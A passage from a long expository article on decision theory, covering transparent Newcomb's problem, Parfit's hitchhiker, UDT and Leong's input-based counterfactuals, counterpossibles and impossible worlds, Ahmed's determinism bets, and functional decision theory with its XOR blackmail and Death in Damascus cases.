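|---|---|---|---|
| In the city, pays | −$1,000 | Big box full, takes it alone | $1,000,000 |
| In the city, refuses | $0 | Big box full, takes both | $1,001,000 |
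| Still in the desert | −$1,000,000 | Big box empty, takes both | $1,000 |

If the driver is right 99% of the time about both those who would pay and those who would refuse, a policy of paying averages −$10,990 and a policy of refusing averages −$990,000. With the boxes, at the same accuracy, a policy of leaving the $1,000 behind averages $990,010 and a policy of taking both averages $11,000. UDT therefore pays the driver and leaves the $1,000. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing causes this, since one story has a vivid pile of money and the other has a death in the desert and a debt to one's rescuer. The problems do differ in that an agent who sees an empty box can still choose what to take, while a hitchhiker left in the desert has no choice to make.

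### A driver who is never wrong

If the driver predicts perfectly, an agent that would refuse to pay never reaches the city, so the agent cannot be in the city and refuse to pay. Yet the driver apparently has to consider that situation to know that she should leave the agent behind. By the principle of explosion, assuming that it occurs would let her prove both that the agent pays and that the agent refuses.

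Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* avoids the difficulty by stipulating that the predictor might be wrong, so an agent that sees a full box and considers taking both is considering something unlikely but possible. Chris Leong's August 2018 post *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* shows how small the chance of error can be. In his example, the driver draws a number from 1 to 10,000, picks up everyone if she draws a 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. Even if she has drawn 120, it is easy to imagine that she drew a 1, in which case an agent that never pays would be in the city.

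Leong doesn't think this settles the perfect case, because an agent may reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently from one that rarely errs. For a UDT agent with the payoffs above, the difference hardly matters. If the driver errs with probability ε, paying is better than refusing by 1,000,000(1 − 2ε) − 1,000(1 − ε) dollars on average, and this advantage changes smoothly as ε falls to zero. But the driver also has to predict other kinds of agent, including one that might pay only drivers it believes to be perfect. If she asks what that agent would do with a slightly fallible driver, she will wrongly leave it in the desert.

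Leong also considers a driver who predicts whether it would be logically coherent for the agent to be in the city. If only agents that pay can coherently be there, she can expect to be paid. He objects that nobody has explained what about an agent makes its presence in the city incoherent. A commitment to refuse to pay "in an impossible situation" is no clearer, because all impossible situations are logically equivalent and a commitment about one would apply to all the others.

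### Asking about an input

Leong's solution is to ask what the agent's program returns when given a record of the observations people make when they reach the city. Anyone can give that record to a program that never pays, run it, and see it return "don't pay". The run involves no contradiction, although no hitchhiker with that program will ever make those observations in the city.

His formal model has three "world models with holes", which describe the world but leave out the agent's decision. In the first, the agent has just met the driver; in the second, it has reached the city; and in the third, it is still in the desert after the driver has gone. Each model has a sequence of observations, which a fixed algorithm f turns into a number that labels the model. The agent's decision algorithm d then turns the number into an action. Because d takes a label as input, it can return an action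 even when the labelled model is contradictory for the agent.

We can work out what agent B would do in a city it can never reach by taking the observations o that an agent A, which can reach the city, would make on arrival, and computing B's response to them, d(f(o)). The driver predicts this response. Leong includes the statement of the problem among the observations, as though an oracle had told the agent the rules, so B's program can take into account that the driver is perfect.

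His follow-up, *A Short Note on UDT*, calls an agent "compatible" with a situation if the agent could be in it without contradiction. For compatible agents, asking about the input gives the same answer as asking about the situation. For incompatible agents, asking about the input explains why they are never in the situation. The driver left them behind because of what their programs return.

Leong realized after writing the first post that UDT already works this way. Dai's program S responds to an input, while M handles the world programs separately, and a UDT1.1 policy specifies an output even for inputs that would be contradictory for the agent to receive. Leong's posts therefore explain UDT more than they propose a new theory.

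Under the proposal, the author of a problem must specify which sequence of observations the predictor uses, because several sequences may lead to the same world model and a program may respond differently to each. *A Short Note on UDT* sets aside predictors that select agents by their source code. If a driver picks up only agents written in a certain way, regardless of what they would do in the city, an agent can't get a ride by changing its response to any input.

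### Four policies for two transparent boxes

The transparent-box problem translates easily into a world program. As before, the agent's procedure A returns 1 for the big box alone and 2 for both boxes, but it now takes what the agent sees as an input:

```
def world():
    big = 1000000 if A("full") == 1 else 0    # the predictor's test
    seen = "full" if big > 0 else "empty"
    choice = A(seen)                          # the agent's choice
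    return big if choice == 1 else big + 1000
```

There are four policies:

| If the big box looks full | If it looks empty | What the predictor does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | Fills it | $1,000,000 |
| Take one | Take both | Fills it | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take one | Leaves it empty | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | Leaves it empty | $1,000 |

The predictor can handle all four policies, because A("full") has a definite value whether or not the agent ever sees a full box. If A would take both boxes on seeing the big one full, the input "full" occurs only in the predictor's test. If A would take only one, the input "empty" never occurs, so the top two policies earn the same amount.

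Under this rule, the predictor's decisions to leave the big box empty can't be checked, because someone who finds it empty never gets to show what they would have done with a full one. A predictor that left every box empty would never make a visible mistake. In Arbital's version, everyone who has seen a full box has taken only that box, while some people who found it empty have been indignant. According to Arbital, they are probably wrong about what they would have done, though the only evidence is the predictor's success with people who saw a full box.

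### Predictions that must match the act

Some versions of the problem use a simpler-sounding rule, on which the predictor fills the big box if and only if the agent will in fact take it alone. The prediction must now match what the agent does after seeing the result of that same prediction. Each policy can be checked by trying both predictions:

| Policy (full / empty) | Predictor expects one and fills the box | Predictor expects both and leaves it empty | Correct predictions |
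|---|---|---|---|
| One / one | Agent takes one: right | Agent takes one: wrong | 1 |
| One / both | Agent takes one: right | Agent takes both: right | 2 |
| Both / one | Agent takes both: wrong | Agent takes one: wrong | 0 |
| Both / both | Agent takes both: wrong | Agent takes both: right | 1 |

An agent that takes both boxes when the big one is full and only the big one when it is empty always does the opposite of what the predictor expected. The predictor will be wrong even if it knows the agent's program perfectly and has unlimited computing power. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that this has nothing to do with causation. The policy also falsifies the purely statistical claim that 99% of one-boxers find the box full and 99% of two-boxers find it empty.

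Therefore, no predictor can show its prediction to every possible agent and always be right about what the agent then does. It can be right if it refuses to play with contrary agents or keeps the prediction hidden. In the original Newcomb's problem, the agent cannot see into the opaque box, so it makes the same choice whether the box is full or empty, and so exactly one prediction is correct. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* instead has the predictor predict the agent's response to one specified observation, as in the world program above.

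If an agent takes one box when the big box is full and both when it is empty, either prediction will come true, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't determine whether the agent gets $1,000,000 or $1,000. If the predictor chooses between the two predictions by tossing a coin, the agent gets $500,500 on average. Taking only the big box whatever it sees guarantees the agent $1,000,000. Under the matching rule, the agent should therefore be disposed to take only the big box even when it is empty and leave a visible $1,000 behind, though it will never have to do so if the predictor is perfect.

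Game theorists who study perfect prediction have found similar limits. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) assumes that if a player had chosen otherwise, the predictor would have anticipated that choice too. According to *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019), this assumption yields exactly one equilibrium in games where players move in turn, can see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between outcomes. Games in normal form, in which each player picks a strategy without seeing the others' choices, have at most one such equilibrium. Some have none, so they have no solution in which every player perfectly predicts the others.

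### What an impossible input tells the agent

Suppose that, under the original rule, A receives the input "full". If A would take one box, the predictor fills the big box, so the real agent does see a million dollars and the input is good evidence. If A would take both, the input comes only from the predictor's test, so A is wrong whenever it believes that there is a million dollars in front of it.

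A program might reason from this that, since it takes both boxes, it must be inside the test and should take one. But then it returns 1 on "full", the predictor fills the real box, and the real agent receives the same input and reasons the same way. The program's premise that it takes both boxes was false. It cannot behave differently in the test and in front of the real boxes, because it gets the same input in both places.

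A causal decision theorist can use this uncertainty to argue for taking one box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) begins with the opaque version and an agent that gives probability 1/2 to being the predictor's simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. Counting only these ordinary causal effects, the expected gain from one-boxing is 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

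The argument also applies to an agent that sees a full transparent box and would take both boxes if the big one were empty. One-boxing gains at least $999,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is not, so the expected payoff favors one-boxing when the probability of being the simulation is above 0.1%. But this assumes that the simulated agent cares about money that only the real one will receive.

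It is also unclear what probability the agent should assign to being a simulation. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time because it tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. The agent's probability of being in the simulation is 1/4 on one standard view and 1/3 on a rival view. They prove that, with suitable beliefs of this kind, CDT can endorse the policy that is best in advance in a wide range of problems. But for some problems where the prediction jumps abruptly as the agent's probabilities of acting change, no reasonable theory of such beliefs always works. Their main model also allows the agent only one possible observation, so it doesn't directly cover transparent boxes.

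In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, Leong rejects the idea that the agent might really be the simulation, arguing that a predictor only has to reproduce the agent's decisions. Whatever it runs could even have the opposite goals, as long as it makes the same choices. But he thinks the simulation matters to how the problem should be read, because "you see a full box", taken literally, leaves one-boxing as the only possible choice when the predictor is perfect. To make it a real decision problem, he relaxes this to "you see a full box, or the predictor simulates you seeing one". He regards this reading as a social convention, not something mathematics can establish. A commenter who had written a short program for the problem replied that Leong was justifying what people already did.

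A reader of *A Short Note on UDT* made the more serious objection that if an observation is only an index for looking up an action in a policy, the agent seems to throw away its understanding of what it sees. Leong replied that the index isn't arbitrary, because every agent that can reach the situation interprets the observation as a sign of that situation. That reply explains what the input "full" represents, but it doesn't give an agent that would take both boxes any reason to believe that the box is full.

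An agent that sees a full box can learn a surprising amount from it. Arbital describes an agent that has until the end of the day to choose and resolves, if the big box is full, to take it alone only if the S&P 500 rises that day. A full box then means that the predictor foresaw a rise, so the agent can buy call options, which pay off if the index goes up. This works only if the predictor can forecast the stock market. A predictor that merely runs the agent's program on the input "full" couldn't supply the closing price the program needs.

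### What the change of question leaves open

The predictor now has a clear task, which is to predict what A returns on "full". But the agent still has to work out what world() would return if A gave a different answer. If A("full") is in fact 1, supposing that it is 2 still leads to a contradiction, and choosing a different input does not avoid this.

As in the original Newcomb's problem, the payoff depends on whether the supposition changes the predictor's call along with the agent's. The table of four policies assumes that it changes both. That assumption seems sensible for a predictor that runs the agent's own code, but it has to come from M, not from the distinction between inputs and situations. If the predictor works out the agent's choice by other means, there may be no second call to change.

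One of Leong's critics accepted that observations are easier to describe than impossible situations, but thought observations would be harder to reason about in unfamiliar examples. Leong suggests applying the method to the question "What if the 1000th digit of pi were even?" One could give a program the input that the digit is even and see how it responds. This avoids the contradiction, but he acknowledges that it offers few hints about how to answer such questions in general. The response shows only what the program does when given the claim, not what else would be true if the digit were even.

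## What theories of counterfactuals say about impossible suppositions

Stalnaker and Lewis developed the standard account of what else would be true under a supposition. It ranks possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, by how closely they resemble the actual world. "If Ann had dropped the cup, it would have broken" is true if the cup breaks in all the closest worlds where Ann drops it. Worlds where gravity also fails don't count because they resemble the actual world less.

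This test is a claim about every world of a certain kind. If there are no such worlds, the claim has no counterexamples and is therefore true, just as "every coin in this pocket is gold" is true of an empty pocket. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible supposition a counterpossible. On the standard account, all counterpossibles are vacuously true, meaning that they are true because nothing could falsify them.

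Mathematical truths hold in every possible world. If A() in fact returns 1, it returns 1 in all of them, even those where a faulty computer displays a 2. Since there is no possible world where A() returns 2, the sentence "If A() returned 2, world() would return $1,000" is vacuously true, and so is the same sentence with $1,001,000.

Suppose an agent puts these conditionals into CDT's formula, with the four payoffs in Newcomb's table as the states. If it knows that A() is 1, every conditional about A() = 2 has probability 1. Two-boxing then scores 0 + 1,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,001,000 = 2,002,000, against 1,000,000 for one-boxing. If it is unsure and gives A() = 1 a probability of r, the scores are

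One box: 1,000,000r + 2,002,000(1 − r)

Both boxes: 2,002,000r + 1,000(1 − r)

The formula scores each option higher the less likely the agent is to choose it. Once the agent is more than about two thirds sure that it will take one box, taking both scores higher.

### Vacuous truth or impossible worlds

The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends the standard result that all counterpossibles are true. He thinks people reject it because they rely on a rule of thumb: once they accept "if P, it would be that Q", they reject "if P, it would be that not Q". The rule works only when P is possible. Mathematicians already reason in a way that fits his view. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and show that a certain number would then both have and lack a prime factor. Both of these conditionals are true if all counterpossibles are.

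Williamson may be right about the English conditional, but an agent can't rank its options with conditionals that are true of every payoff. It would need some other relation between its options and their results.

Many counterpossibles also seem informative. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, the hypothesis that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P equalled NP, the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail. That claim seems sensible even if someone proves that P does not equal NP.

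Daniel Nolan proposed in 1997 that the ranking of worlds should include impossible ones, so that such claims can be non-trivially true or false. Timothy Luke Williamson (not Timothy Williamson) and Alexander Sandgren adopt his proposal in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021). A counterfactual is still true if its consequent holds in all the closest worlds where its supposition holds, but those worlds may now be impossible.

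Some impossible worlds are much less like ours than others. In Nolan's "explosion" world, every statement is true. Another of his worlds is just like ours except that Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle, which mathematicians have proved impossible. Williamson and Sandgren therefore adopt a principle they call Localised Impossibility: other things being equal, the more impossible facts a world contains, the further it is from ours.

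Without some such principle, every counterfactual would be true again. We can add the consequent as a further truth to any world where the supposition is true and the consequent false. The new world is contradictory, but if contradictions don't make a world more distant from ours, it is as close to ours as the old one was. Doing this to every such world would remove all the counterexamples.

### A closeness ordering for Newcomb's program

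In a possible world, logic determines what follows from the supposition. Impossible worlds don't have to obey logic, so the ordering of worlds has to determine the result of every other computation that affects the payoff. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic break when a deterministic algorithm returns something other than its real output, and how that affects other algorithms. The agent must also be able to apply the ordering to its source code before it knows which of its options is the impossible one.

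Williamson and Sandgren do not defend a precise ranking of worlds. Their principle favours worlds with fewer impossible facts, but in Newcomb's program the answer depends on how one counts those facts.

Suppose that A() is 1, and consider two worlds where the agent takes both boxes. In one, only the agent's call to A returns 2, and the payoff is $1,001,000. In the other, both calls return 2, and the payoff is $1,000. If we count faulty runs, the first world has one and the second has two, so the first is closer. If we count false mathematical facts, the second world has only "A() = 2", while the first also has a program with two different outputs, so the second is closer. The same choice arises if A() is really 2:

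| What the ordering counts | Payoffs if A() is really 1 | Payoffs if A() is really 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | One box $1,000,000; both $1,001,000 | One box $0; both $1,000 |
| False mathematical facts | One box $1,000,000; both $1,000 | One box $1,000,000; both $1,000 |

An agent that counts faulty runs takes both boxes, and an agent that counts false mathematical facts takes one. Williamson and Sandgren also give priority to matching the past, which favours the first row if the predictor filled the box before the agent chose. This suits them as causal decision theorists, but it means the ordering doesn't help resolve Newcomb's problem, because choosing the ordering requires taking a side first.

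Counting false facts is also harder than it looks in the table. A program reaches its output through many small steps, so supposing that "A() = 2" means supposing that at least one of those steps is also different. Suppose A returns 1 because it finds that 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000. If that comparison fails everywhere, the supposition may also disrupt the program that pays out the money. If it fails only inside A, the ordering needs a rule for which computations count as A. Researchers have also tried measuring closeness by the length of proofs, which has its own problems.

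### When the past and the laws settle the choice

Determinism raises a similar problem that is easy to confuse with this one. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the laws and the distant past together settle whether a person will raise her hand. Even if they settle that she won't, her raising it involves no contradiction. She does raise it in some possible worlds with a different past or different laws, but a different past would not make A() equal 2.

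Causal decision theorists want to hold fixed everything outside the agent's control, including the past and the laws of nature. Schwarz (2014) points out in *Decision-making under determinism* that, under determinism, an agent that supposes it acts otherwise cannot hold both fixed.

On Lewis's account, the closest worlds where someone acts differently match ours until shortly before the act. Then a "small miracle", such as one extra neuron firing, violates our laws of nature just enough to change what the person does.

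The philosopher Arif Ahmed used this account to attack CDT in *Causal Decision Theory Is False* (2010). He describes Suzie, who accepts one bet by raising her hand and another by lowering it. Both bets concern the proposition P that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she will lower her hand.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
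| Suzie raises her hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Suzie lowers her hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie is certain that determinism is true. She therefore knows that if she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1, and that if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1. But a small miracle just before her choice would not change the distant past, so CDT gives P the same probability q for both acts:

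U(raise) = 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1

U(lower) = q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

According to CDT, raising her hand is worth $9 more to Suzie than lowering it, whatever q is, although she is certain to lose money by raising it. According to EDT, she should lower it.

Ahmed acknowledges that this case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, but he thinks it is more damaging because it requires belief only in determinism, not in a fantastic predictor. Everyone he asked, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred the winning bet, including the causal decision theorists, who denied that CDT recommends the other one. The poll was informal, but it suggests that many two-boxers do not want to extend their reasoning to this case.

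In another of Ahmed's cases, Betting on the Laws, a scientist must endorse or deny a deterministic system of laws L, and cares only about being right. She is almost certain that L is true, so she should obviously endorse it. On Lewis's account, however, denying L would succeed whenever endorsing it would. If L is true and she endorses it, the closest worlds where she denies it contain a miracle, so L is false there and her denial is correct. If she actually denies L but would have been right to endorse it, then L holds in the closest worlds where she endorses it. Those worlds share our past, and L is deterministic, so if L were also true here, she would have endorsed it here. She didn't, so L is false and her denial is correct. CDT therefore never counts endorsing L as better than denying it, however strong her evidence for L.

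One reply is to keep the laws fixed and let the past vary. Williamson and Sandgren answer with a case, Betting on History, in which the scientist must endorse or deny a claim about an earlier state of the universe. If the past would have been different had she acted differently, she again does no worse by denying a claim she is almost sure is true.

Their own solution uses impossible worlds that share our past and laws but in which the agent acts differently. This requires some impossible worlds to be closer to ours than any possible world where the agent acts differently, which Nolan allows. The requirement makes no difference for "A() = 2", since no possible world satisfies that supposition. With this ordering, endorsing L succeeds exactly when L is true, so under CDT the scientist should endorse it if she thinks it more likely true than not. Readers who dislike impossible worlds can instead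 take the bet to be about the laws of the actual world, which a miracle in some other world does not affect.

Neither solution helps Suzie, whose bet already concerns the actual laws. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) proposes a further rule for cases like hers, Selective Causal Decision Theory. Before calculating expected utility, the agent discards every combination of act and state that it knows would violate the actual laws. For each act, it then rescales its probabilities over the remaining states. Suzie discards "raise, P is true" and "lower, P is false". This leaves −$1 for raising her hand and $1 for lowering it, so she lowers it.

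Some causal decision theorists say that Suzie has no genuine decision, because each state leaves her only one possible act. Sandgren and Williamson reply with a case that has three acts and three states, where each state rules out a different act. The first act would pay $100 in the state that rules it out, and it pays nothing in the other two. Each of the other acts pays $10 in both of the states that allow it. Every state leaves the agent two possible acts, so it does have a decision to make. But ordinary CDT can recommend the first act because of the $100, even though the agent cannot perform that act in the state where it would pay.

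Sandgren and Williamson still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They discard outcomes that would break the laws, and a good prediction record alone doesn't show that any outcome would. Their verdict on Newcomb's program is less clear, because an agent that reads the program can see that $0 and $1,001,000 are mathematically impossible. If their rule also covered mathematical impossibility, the agent would discard both payoffs, compare $1,000,000 with $1,000, and take one box. They leave room for this extension by saying that breaking a law is sufficient, but perhaps not necessary, for discarding an outcome.

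The extended rule would fail, however, for an agent that already knew its own output. If the agent had proved that A() is 1, it would have to discard every outcome of taking both boxes. Because the rule forbids any act with no outcomes left, the agent would then take one box even if the payoffs favoured taking both. The rule therefore works only if the agent can recognise some impossibilities without knowing its own choice.

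The debate about determinism continues. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga uses Betting on the Laws and a second case to argue against a wide range of theories that evaluate acts by supposing that they are performed. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends causal decision theory, partly by treating the laws as predictors. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, outlines a semantics in which a different choice would have required neither a violation of the laws nor a different beginning of the universe.

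### Identifying counterfactuals by their role in deliberation

Williamson and Sandgren reject the different-past account because it leads to bad bets, and they would reject it even if it matched ordinary speech. On a stronger view, associated with the philosopher Andrew Bacon, "if I did a, s would obtain" expresses whichever relation between acts and states a rational agent should use to weigh its options. A measure of closeness that led to bad decisions would therefore be the wrong one for interpreting counterfactuals.

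This makes the dispute about vacuous truth less important. If every English counterpossible is true, the English conditional can't play this role when the supposition is "A() = 2", and we should look for a relation that can.

But it doesn't determine which relation to choose. A two-boxer thinks a rational agent should hold the predictor's call fixed, and a one-boxer thinks the agent should change both calls, so each can say that their own relation plays the role.

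The circularity matters less to someone building a theory than to an agent using one. A theorist can start with cases where nearly everyone agrees, find an ordering that gets them right, and apply it to disputed cases. But the agreed cases may not settle the dispute. Suzie's bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, so applying the popular verdict about her to that problem would mean taking one box. Sandgren and Williamson accept the verdict about Suzie but still favor taking both boxes, because they think only her case involves a known violation of the laws.

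Comparing earnings does not by itself escape the circle. In Newcomb's problem, a program that returns 1 earns more than one that returns 2, and this ordinary mathematical fact involves no impossible supposition. But Lewis's reply still applies, because the two programs faced boxes with different contents. The comparison shows what a given program would have earned by choosing differently only if we accept that the predictor's copy of it would have chosen differently too.

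A deliberating agent can't begin with the verdict, because the verdict is what it is trying to compute. The definition of M in UDT leaves the same gap, since it specifies M's role but not how to calculate M's probabilities from the programs the agent is given. The agent needs that calculation to make a choice.

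## Treating the decision as the output of a function

Functional decision theory (FDT) assumes that if an agent's decision function had a different output, everything that depends on the function would change with it and everything else would stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares draw these dependencies as arrows in a graph. FDT's recommendation is easy to calculate from the graph, but nobody has a general method for drawing the graph.

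### From timeless decision theory to FDT

Yudkowsky presented an earlier theory of this kind, timeless decision theory (TDT), in 2010. Soares and Fallenstein credit him and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with independently seeing that a decision theory should vary the logical output of the agent's algorithm rather than the physical output of its hardware. Dai's UDT combines this idea with the choice of a whole policy.

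Gibbard and Harper claimed that no rational agent can both take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. In each problem, the agent's act has no effect on whether it gets a large prize (the million, or freedom from cancer), and the agent only chooses whether to take a small one. In one of his arguments, Yudkowsky answered this claim by imagining a CDT agent that is offered two binding commitments: to take one box, starting before the predictor makes its prediction, and to refrain from smoking, starting before the cancer spreads. The agent would commit to taking one box, since that makes the million far more likely, but would refuse to give up smoking, since that does nothing for its health. So the two problems differ in a way that even a causal theorist should recognize.

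Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure the other will too, although no signal passes between them and their designs may differ. A merely statistical link is weaker. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down the Paris calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different.

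A competent predictor has a model of the agent's decision function, so its prediction and the agent's act depend on the same function. A lesion has no such model, and its tendency to cause cancer does not depend on what the agent decides.

Yudkowsky and Soares found that an agent can't avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if it ran some other function. The predictor is predicting the output of d, the function the agent really runs. For the supposed prediction to match the supposed act, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d gave the other function's output, which is the same impossible supposition it was trying to avoid.

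### The formula and the graph

FDT borrows its machinery from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causation. A causal model has a probability distribution P over some variables and a graph G with arrows from causes to effects. The operation do(ACT = a) sets the act to a, cuts the arrows that lead into it, and recalculates only the variables downstream. If x is what the agent has observed and V is its utility, CDT chooses the action a that maximizes

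E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT chooses the action a that maximizes

E(V | do(F(x) = a))

where F(x) is a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of FDT itself, given that model and the observation x. The self-reference is harmless. An agent can have a variable for a value it hasn't yet worked out, and a standard theorem about computable functions shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

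The formulas also differ in that CDT conditions on the observation x, while FDT uses x only to pick which variable to set. An FDT agent that sees a full transparent box sets its output for the input "full" and then recalculates whether the box would be full, so it leaves the $1,000 behind.

Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred a more general operation that takes any mathematical sentence and returns what would be the case if it were true. It is unclear how to define one, so they make the graph an input to the theory, as it is in CDT.

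In Newcomb's problem the two theories use graphs of nearly the same shape. In both, the prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the box's contents and the act together determine the payoff. They differ in the node that lies behind both act and prediction, and in where the agent intervenes:

| | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Node behind both act and prediction | The agent's predisposition | The output of its decision function |
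| What the agent sets | The act | The output of the function |
| Arrow from that node to the act | Cut | Kept |
| Effect on the prediction | None | Changes with the output |

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, setting the function's output to "one box" makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "both" makes it 1% likely. One-boxing then has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. EDT gets the same values by treating the choice as evidence about the prediction, while FDT gets them from the prediction's dependence on the function's output.

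An FDT agent that has followed this reasoning is nearly certain that it will take one box and that the box is full. It still doesn't switch to taking both, because supposing that it takes both means supposing that the function's output is different, in which case the box is probably empty.

The graph for the smoking lesion problem has no arrow from the decision function to cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking, and therefore which of two decision functions it runs, but the agent cannot tell which. Changing the output of the function used by agents who like smoking does not change the probability p of having the lesion, so smoking is better by p × $1,000. FDT thus recommends both one-boxing and smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares still call the smoking lesion problem badly confused and advise philosophers to abandon it. In a population of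 EDT agents, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The problem therefore works only if the EDT agent has false beliefs about its own population.

### A letter about termites

They prefer to criticize EDT with a case called XOR blackmail. XOR means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. The probability of termites is 1%. A perfect predictor, known to be honest, finds out whether the rumour is true. It then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of two statements is true: the house has termites, or she would pay on receiving the letter. The letter explains this rule.

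| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Being disposed to pay costs $990 more on average than being disposed to refuse, and doesn't change the chance of termites. But once the letter has arrived, EDT recommends paying. If the agent has received the letter and pays, the house has no termites and she loses $1,000. If she has received it and refuses, the house certainly has termites and she loses $1,000,000. Ellery Eells's defence of EDT doesn't help, because the agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly. The predictor can therefore extract money from EDT agents by sending them a letter which, because they are disposed to pay, means that their house has no termites.

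In Soares and Fallenstein's earlier version, the loss is larger. An artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter's sender asks for $100 million. An agent that would refuse loses $0.6 million on average. An agent that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, because it pays in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal.

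CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. A CDT agent who has received the letter holds everything but her act fixed, so she imagines having paid $1,000 and still having whatever termites she has. If she has them, this means imagining that the perfect predictor made a mistake. An FDT agent sets her response to the letter. This changes whether the letter arrives, but the graph has no arrow from her response to the termites, so their probability stays at 1% and she compares an expected loss of $10,990 if she pays with $10,000 if she refuses.

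However, the case isn't decisive evidence for FDT's graph. An EDT agent that used its prior probabilities to choose a response before the letter came would also find the termites 1% likely whether it planned to pay or refuse, so it would refuse. EDT goes wrong here because it updates on the letter before choosing.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that EDT keeps every correlation between the act and the world, while CDT makes the opposite mistake and discards some that it needs. Their example is Death in Damascus. Death is a perfect predictor and has already written down the city where he will collect the agent tomorrow. The agent can stay in Damascus or spend $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and survival would be worth $1,000,000. FDT recommends staying, since Death will be in the right city whatever the agent does and fleeing would only waste the money. A CDT agent concludes that it should flee if it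 expects to stay, and that it should stay if it expects to flee. A procedure from the philosopher James Joyce lets it settle at the point where it is indifferent, with a 50.05% probability of staying.

Now someone offers this agent, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict, which would give the agent an even chance of survival. The agent declines because its calculation treats Death's location as independent of its own, and so already gives it about an even chance of surviving without the coin. Yet the agent knows that without the coin it will certainly die. Such cases do not persuade defenders of CDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) says he knows of no case where CDT, properly spelled out, gives a verdict he would call wrong.

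### Recognizing the same function

All these results rely on graphs that the theorist drew by hand. An agent would have to produce its own graph from a description of its world. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein tried to define UDT with such graphs and explained why doing so is hard.

A detailed description of the world refers to transistors or neurons, not decisions. To apply CDT, one has to group some of these parts into a single node that represents the agent's act. FDT and UDT also require separating algorithms from the hardware that runs them and recognizing when two machines run the same algorithm. An opponent's copy of the agent's algorithm might be in another programming language, or its author might have disguised it.

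Finding every exact copy would still not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein describe a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the same payoffs as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent should get

Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

An agent that looked only for exact copies of itself would miss the connection and defect. Even with the connection, cooperating is better only if the opponent's choice matches the agent's more than 75% of the time.

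This opponent refers directly to the agent's algorithm. It is harder to decide what should happen to an algorithm that only correlates with the agent's, such as a person's rough mental model of the agent, or another agent that shares most of its code. Changing the agent's output should presumably change some of these and not others, but Soares and Fallenstein found no account of how changing one mathematical fact affects another.

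Even the calculator example shows the difficulty. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog post, discusses what it would mean for 6288 + 1048 not to equal 7336. Taken literally, the supposition leads to an explosion like the one from A() = 2, so it follows that no number equals itself. Alternatively, addition might be a different operation with a built-in exception. The second reading limits the consequences, but arithmetic provides no reason to prefer it.

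Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that working out the structure of subjunctive dependence is perhaps FDT's largest open problem, but they regard it as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though it may well be true, and people have some ability to notice that others are predicting them. These abilities are a fair reason to think that useful heuristics exist. But nobody has settled the twin prime conjecture, so a mathematician who supposes it false is supposing something that might be true. An agent's graph must also work for outputs that the agent can already prove it won't give.

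### Cutting links and forgetting facts

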